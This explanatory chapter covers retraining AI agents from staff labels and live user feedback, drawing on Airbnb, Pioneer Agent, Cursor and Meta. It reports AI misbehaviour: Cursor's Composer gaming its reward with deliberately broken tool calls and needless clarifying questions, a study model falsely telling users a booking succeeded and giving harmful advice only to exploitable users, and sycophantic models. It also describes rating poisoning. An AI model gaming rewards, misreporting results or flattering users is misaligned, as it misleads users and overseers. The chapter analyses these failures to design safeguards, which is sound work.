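Airbnb collected better labels by asking its support staff to make them while they worked. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, tested this with 40 employees who answered American customers by message. For each case, a model found relevant documents and suggested two replies. The employee then recorded four things:

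- which reply was better, and by how much;
- whether they used the reply, and why;
- whether the documents were relevant;
- what information was missing.

The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day for each employee. Zhao and colleagues report that employees who labelled cases stayed as productive as those who did not. People and a language model checked the labels for contradictions, such as when an employee marked a policy as irrelevant and then relied on it.

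The pilot's gains look smaller beside the results of Airbnb's earlier method, in which people labelled old cases in spreadsheets.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Before retraining | Trained on old-style labels | Trained on the pilot's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the first 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
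| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Airbnb reports improvements of 11.7% in finding documents and 8.4% in helpfulness over the model before retraining. Training on the old labels alone produced about 40–70% of each gain in the table. The test cases also came from the end of the pilot, which favours a model trained on the rest of the pilot. Language models scored helpfulness, and each of the two scoring methods agreed with experts only about 80% of the time.

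People also preferred the retrained model's replies, choosing them in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. Employees' use of the suggested replies rose by 4.5%, though the paper gives neither the starting rate nor a margin of error.

The clearest benefit is speed, as the new method cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks. Employees could also report missing information that nobody would have found by rating replies. In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, labels for missing information were more reliable when employees made them during the conversation (76.5% agreement with reviewers) than afterwards (63.9%). Timing made little difference to the other labels, so staff under time pressure can leave those until later.

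When Airbnb trained on the replies that employees clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only the preferred replies that employees had also used raised the citation score to 0.137, with a smaller gain in helpfulness, to 0.718. An employee may like a clear reply without checking its sources, so the shop should check the facts in both replies in a pair before training on it.

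Airbnb's staff read each suggestion before a customer saw it. A team whose agent acts without this review needs stronger tests before it can safely copy the faster schedule.

### Pioneer Agent's automated retraining

Pioneer Agent automates nearly the whole process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads failures that a judge has already marked, groups them, and decides which ones training can fix. It tests the faulty model on new inputs to confirm each weakness, builds a training set, and tries several ways to train. By default, Pioneer Agent accepts a new model if it scores at least 96% on the failures and gets no more than two previously correct cases wrong.

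Atreja and colleagues, who work at the company that makes Pioneer Agent, tested it on a small model that sorts requests into 30 types. The model got 453 of 2,999 requests from a public benchmark wrong, an accuracy of 84.9%. Pioneer Agent found, for example, that the model confused "change language" with "translate". It built 1,254 training examples, and the retrained model got 450 of the 453 failures right. The run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

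The paper reports a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. Those failures also supplied material for the training set, so the second figure partly measures memorisation. On 198 requests that the old model had sorted correctly, the new one made one mistake. Its true error rate on such requests could be as high as about 3%, or roughly 70 of the 2,546 that the old model sorted correctly. A fresh sample of requests would have given a fairer figure.

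The system then added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining errors. The score on the failures dropped to 98.5%, and the system went back to the earlier model. The drop is only about four cases and could be chance, but keeping the earlier model was sensible because the extra training had brought no gain.

Another experiment tested how bad data affects retraining by altering mathematics questions, for instance changing "bought" to "didn't buy", without changing the answers. Over three rounds with more and more altered questions, scores fell from 71.6% to 64.7% with ordinary retraining but rose from 75.9% to 81.2% with Pioneer Agent. The setup favoured Pioneer Agent because the ordinary method trained on many uncorrected answers and couldn't return to an earlier model.

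When both methods received correct answers, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2% and training only on clean questions scored 71.2%, a difference of about six questions out of 572. Removing bad examples therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and a team can do that without an automated system. Pioneer Agent also depends on the judge that marks the failures, and it doesn't yet support preference training.

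### Rules for the training data

These studies show that a team can easily overestimate what training has achieved. The shop can avoid most of the problems by preparing its data in this order.

1. Record each example's origin and consent. The record should name the source session, whoever wrote the correction (a person or a model), and the permission that covers training. Permission to replay a conversation may not cover training on it.
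2. Remove duplicates before dividing the data. Otherwise, copies of the same message can end up in both training and testing. NVIDIA's routing data shrank from 761 examples to 685 at this step. The shop should also look for near-copies, such as one complaint sent with two different greetings.
3. Divide by customer and by time. The shop could train on sessions from April to June and test on July sessions from customers who don't appear in the training data. A random split would put parts of one customer's dispute on both sides.
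4. Keep test cases out of everything that produces training data. This includes the examples that a model imitates when it generates synthetic ones.
5. Mix in ordinary successes. Pioneer Agent takes 10–20% of its examples from a fine-tuned model's earlier training data, while Airbnb used equal parts of old and new data for its reply model.
6. Honour deletion requests. The shop must be able to find and delete everything it made from a customer's session, including preference pairs, tests and synthetic copies.

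Deleting a record doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it. If the shop starts each training run from the original base model, the next version won't have trained on the deleted session. Pioneer Agent also restarts from the base model, but does so to make each model's faults easier to trace to its current training data.

### Forgetting and over-correction

A model can lose old abilities while it learns a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards, caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. It attributes this to on-policy data, meaning answers produced by the model version being trained. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found the same pattern and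 linked forgetting to how far the model's answers on the new task move from its original ones.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the difference comes from poorly chosen settings. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools, a version trained with smaller updates scored only 1 point lower on the new task than one trained with larger updates, but kept 9 points more of its older abilities. Settings don't explain all of the difference, though. On legal questions, the on-policy method they tested lost 5.4 points of older abilities, against 9.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

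Nothing they measured on the new task during training, including the loss, indicated severe forgetting, so they could detect it only by testing the model's old abilities. Three small tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine tests did. The shop should choose between training runs in the same way, using its regression suite as well as the new refund cases.

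Replaying old tasks also reduces forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that has the latest model answer a few old prompts again and adds the answers that pass a check to the training data. In the hardest test, a standard measure of forgetting fell from 13.93 to 2.29 when the method replayed 1% of the old prompts, and to 0.65 when it replayed 10%.

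The model can also over-correct by applying the new lesson too widely. If every training example contains a forgotten second item, the agent may start refunding items that customers want to keep. For each such example, the shop should add a similar one with a different right answer, such as one in which the customer returned the kettle but only asks a question about the toaster. Pioneer Agent uses the same rule for difficult cases.

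A small amount of over-correction can cancel the whole gain, because successes are much more common than failures. Suppose training halves the number of overlooked messages, from 900 a day to 450. The agent completes 18,000 sessions a day, so if the new model fails in just 2.5% of those, it adds 450 failures and the shop has gained nothing. If the new failures send money to the wrong people, the shop is much worse off.

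### Releasing the retrained model

A retrained model is a new candidate, even if the prompt and tools are the same, so it has to go through every release step again. Passing the toaster tests shows only that it learned the correction it was trained on. The red team must repeat its attacks, because most of the forgetting that Joshi and colleagues measured was in tasks where the model writes its own answer, including tests of resistance to misuse. People also need to recheck the LLM judge on some of the new model's sessions, and the approval decision must use a measure that wasn't used in training.

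These steps limit how often the shop can retrain. The canary, the A/B test and the wait to count returning customers together take at least 31 days, so a team that retrained every week would produce four more models before it finished testing the first. The shop should combine its corrections into one training run, at most once a month, and fix urgent errors by changing code or prompts.

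## Training on live user behaviour

Some companies retrain far more often than once a month. They skip the human labelling and train the model directly on what users do next. If a programmer keeps the code an agent wrote, the training system counts a success, and if the programmer deletes it, a failure. This is reinforcement learning with real customers instead of practice tasks, and it runs in a loop:

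1. Serve a version of the model to users.
2. Record how each user reacts.
3. Turn the reaction into a number, the reward.
4. Update the model's weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
5. Run automated tests on the updated model.
6. Release it and start again.

Training on live user behaviour is attractive mainly because it is realistic. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, can copy a programmer's computer for training but can't simulate the programmer nearly as well. Live use also covers qualities that benchmarks measure poorly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples, communication style and how much effort the model puts into a task.

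Practice tasks still have advantages over live requests. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, engineers from Cursor and its infrastructure supplier, Fireworks, point out that a model can attempt one practice task 16 or 128 times. Training can then compare its good attempts with its bad ones. The model gets only one attempt at a live request, and a bad attempt annoys a customer. Cursor therefore trains in simulation first and uses live training to refine a model that people already find useful.

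*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies usually limit live training to one component of a larger system, and use it more where decisions repeat often and feedback comes quickly. The refund shop could let its agent learn from customers when to ask for an order number, but not where to send refunds.

### Cursor Tab and on-policy data

Tab is Cursor's autocomplete. It suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

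0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make no suggestion when its estimate of p is lower. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which estimates the best change to the weights as:

average of [reward × gradient of ln π(action | situation)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to the action it took. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

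On-policy data matters because the average has to cover actions as the current model would choose them. Suppose the shop's old model asked for an order number in 1% of sessions and its new model asks in 20%. In 10,000 sessions from the old model, only 100 contain the question, although the new model would ask it in 2,000. If the team recorded the old model's probabilities, it can count each of those 100 sessions 20 times. But then 100 customers represent 2,000, and a few unusual ones can push the update in the wrong direction.

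Cursor avoids this problem by releasing each new version quickly and collecting fresh data from it. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main gain was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49. Jackson and colleagues don't report how they compared the two models or give a margin of error.

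### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands rather than just completing a line of code. In March 2026 Cursor announced that it could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs automated tests before release. Jackson and colleagues write that even with on-policy data, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch.

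They report these A/B test results for Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are plausible, but the post gives no sample size or margin of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they can't fully rule out that the model got better at earning rewards without getting better at programming.

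A five-hour cycle leaves almost no time for people to review a version. In the 31 days that the shop needs for one release, Composer could go through about 149 versions. Five hours is also too short to show reliably whether a version makes more rare errors. In that time the shop handles about 4,200 sessions and misdirects about two refunds. A version that doubled the error rate would misdirect about four, but the current version would misdirect four or more in 16% of five-hour periods.

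Second, small losses add up much faster than with ordinary releases. If each of the 149 versions lowered the completion rate by 0.02 percentage points, the rate would fall from 90% to 87% in a month.

### Two reward hacks

Composer learned ways to raise its reward without helping users. The first exploited Cursor's practice of discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

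Cursor has not published its reward values, but a hypothetical example shows the flaw. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call gets no reward, which has the same effect on training as a reward of 0, so it is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward.

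A team should therefore check all the data its pipeline discards. If the shop dropped sessions in which the customer left without replying, its agent could benefit from wearing out customers who had difficult requests until they gave up.

In the second, subtler hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward made it stop asking, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply.

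Tab's reward has the same structure, and it works well there. A programmer loses little when autocomplete suggests nothing, so 0 is a fair reward in that case, but an agent fails if it does nothing when asked to make a change.

With the same invented values, an edit that has a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.2 and a question has a reward of 0, so the agent asks. If the answer doesn't help, the agent faces the same choice and asks again. One possible fix is to subtract 0.3 for each question and add up the rewards over the whole session.

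| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Edits at once, with a 40% chance of being right | −0.2 |
| Asks a question that raises the chance to 80%, then edits | −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Asks a question that doesn't help, then edits | −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 |

The agent should now ask only when the answer is likely to help. Cursor also fixed its reward function and reports that this stabilised the behaviour, but it has not published the new formula.

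### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has described a slower loop in more detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model that plays invented characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025.

For each version, Meta collected recent conversations and paid annotators to compare possible replies. It trained reward models on these comparisons and used their scores to train the next chat model. It then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The tests mainly measured engagement breadth, which is the average share of periods in the week in which a person used the product, and engagement depth, which is the average amount of use among people who used it at all.

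Seven of the eight releases raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The depth figure leaves out people who never engaged, so a version that drove away casual users could raise it without anybody using the product more.

Version 12 was the exception: in its A/B test, breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell 2.9%. Meta compares versions by win rate, which is how often a reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old one's. Successful releases usually had a win rate of 50–65%. Version 12's was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testers.

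Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Their other results support this. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.2% of October's, when guessing would give 50%. Scores become less reliable as a new version's replies differ more from those that annotators have judged.

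Meta now keeps the win rate below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed these limits, and engagement grew again. The 65% figure is based on one clear failure, so another team would need to find its own limit. The limit also restricts only how much each version changes, so a model could stay within it and still become steadily more flattering.

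Fresh data also helped at Meta, which trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second.

A model trained on recent conversations also picks up the previous version's habits. When Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, the chat model's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply during training, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Correcting the reward therefore does not always prevent this, and Meta now also cleans the conversations.

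The whole project aimed to increase engagement. Meta also tracked safety, needless refusals and whether characters followed their instructions, and the share of replies that broke instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the A/B tests don't show whether people were better off, because someone who learns something useful can produce the same engagement numbers as someone who chats late into the night out of loneliness.

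### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas live users who want working code complain or undo the change, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They say this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want.

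Cursor's experience only partly supports the argument. Cursor discovered the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and the problem would have grown if the company had relied on the reward alone.

Older evidence also suggests that users can reward a model for deceiving them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

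The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In a simulated therapy task where only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and gave harmful advice only to them. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not change.

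These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed them to be exploitable, so the study shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. OpenAI later released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Its training included a reward based on users' ratings, which suggested that real feedback could cause similar problems.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, looking for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Users gave conversations containing such replies a thumbs-up more often than average.

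Ratings were well below average when users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, because they had noticed the harm. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, since they hadn't noticed that harm.

The study compares different conversations, so it can't show how the same user would have rated a better answer. People who leave ratings are also not typical users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change this kind of behaviour. A carefully built reward model can therefore avoid some of the bias in raw ratings without correcting the problem.

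*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic model or one that was willing to disagree. People who used the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its replies 9% higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, and were more willing to use it again.

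Neither study trained a model on these ratings, so they show that the incentive exists but not what training on it would do. Together with the 2024 study, they suggest that Cursor's argument holds when users can quickly see whether the work is good. Users react badly within minutes to a program that crashes, but they may react well to code with a security flaw or to the shop's false confirmations.

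### Skewed feedback

Even honest ratings can misrepresent how often sessions fail. Suppose the shop's customers rate 2% of completed sessions and 10% of failed ones. Each day the shop would receive 360 ratings of completed sessions and 200 of failed ones, so failures would make up 36% of ratings but only 10% of sessions. The shop could correct this by weighting the ratings if it knew both response rates, but weighting would not correct for the 120 false confirmations a day that customers mistake for successes.

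Meta found four distortions in its own signals:

- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, which favoured long answers over questions.
- Many ratings came at the end of a chat, where thanks and compliments are common, so the signal favoured flattery.
- The share of positive ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict a rating from the activity without judging the reply.
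- Reward models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Clarifying questions earned too little reward at Meta and too much at Cursor, so a team can't assume that a bias found in one product will be in the same direction in its own. After these findings and the failure of version 12, Meta stopped using predicted user reactions as a direct reward and uses them only as an extra score when choosing which replies to train on.

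### Deliberate poisoning

Some users may leave false ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person with an ordinary account could use prompts and ratings alone to change a model for everyone. In tests on small models, a few hundred malicious ratings were enough to make a model repeat false claims or write insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary regression suite could miss the attack.

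The malicious ratings made up a sizeable share of the training data in these tests, and a large company would have far more honest ratings. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share, so a team shouldn't rely on honest ratings to dilute the malicious ones.

The shop can limit how much any one account contributes to an update, hold back sudden bursts of similar ratings until a person has read them, and check rated sessions against its payment records. The model should never learn facts such as the refund policy from ratings.

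### Long tasks and late outcomes

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since users would judge a finished piece of work. This feedback would also be harder to use, because if a user rejects the result of 300 steps, the reward doesn't show which step was wrong. A short training cycle favours short tasks, because a six-hour task can't finish within a five-hour cycle. The Cursor engineer interviewed by Sequoia Capital expects the company to lengthen its cycle as tasks get longer.

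Slow outcomes conflict with the need for on-policy data. If the shop waits seven days to see whether a customer comes back, a model on a five-hour cycle will have changed 33 times before the reward arrives. If the shop doesn't wait, the model trains on the customer's first impression. For refunds, accurate rewards matter more than recent ones, so the shop should wait and accept a slower cycle.

An agent can learn more from rare feedback by repeating the task offline. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a method that restores a saved copy of the user's workspace and has the agent try the task several more times. A model turns the user's comment into a list of criteria and scores the new attempts. Training then favours attempts that score above the group's average.

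The method leaves the user's score out of that average because users' scores differ systematically from the model's. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their average is 0.6. Including a user's score of 1.0 would raise the average to 0.7, and the best new attempt would no longer count as better than average. The method gives the team several attempts for each comment without experimenting on the customer, but a model grades them, so people still need to check its grading.

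### Checks on the training loop

As with any retrained model, the team should keep at least one measure of success out of the reward. The shop could reward refunds that match its payment records and hold out the number of customers who return within seven days and a weekly human review of 200 random sessions. If the reward keeps rising while a held-out measure gets worse, the team should stop training. The team should not also use the held-out measures to pick the best of many versions, or the loop will start to exploit them too.

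A second safeguard is to limit how much each update can change the model. A common way is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The setting β works as it does in DPO. If the shop's agent has a 10% chance of asking a question and an update raises it to 20%, KL is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04. If the update raises it to 50%, KL is 0.51, so the penalty is more than ten times as large.

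Many small steps can still add up to a large one, so the shop also needs a frozen comparison group. It could leave 5% of customers on one fixed version for a month, which gives 30,000 sessions. With the earlier allowance for repeat customers, that is enough to measure the difference in completion rates to within about 0.4 percentage points, so the slow fall from 90% to 87% would be obvious. The shop must still apply security fixes to the frozen version, and it should keep that version's sessions out of the training data.

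Averages can hide harm to a small group. If the agent began to mislead half of the most trusting 2% of customers, the overall share of customers misled would rise by only one percentage point, and a random sample of 50 sessions would contain about one customer from that group. The shop should instead replay several thousand recent requests through the frozen and current versions, and have people read the 50 pairs of replies that differ most. It should also count simple behaviours, such as questions, refusals, failed tool calls and transfers to staff, and investigate the largest changes even when the reward has improved. Cursor's count of edits was a check of this kind.

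The shop could run short cycles on a small group of customers who have agreed to take part, and release a version to everyone else only after the full process. But 5% of its traffic is 1,000 sessions a day, while Cursor needs billions of tokens for each update. With so little traffic, the shop will probably learn more from a few hundred carefully labelled errors a month than from its customers' immediate reactions.
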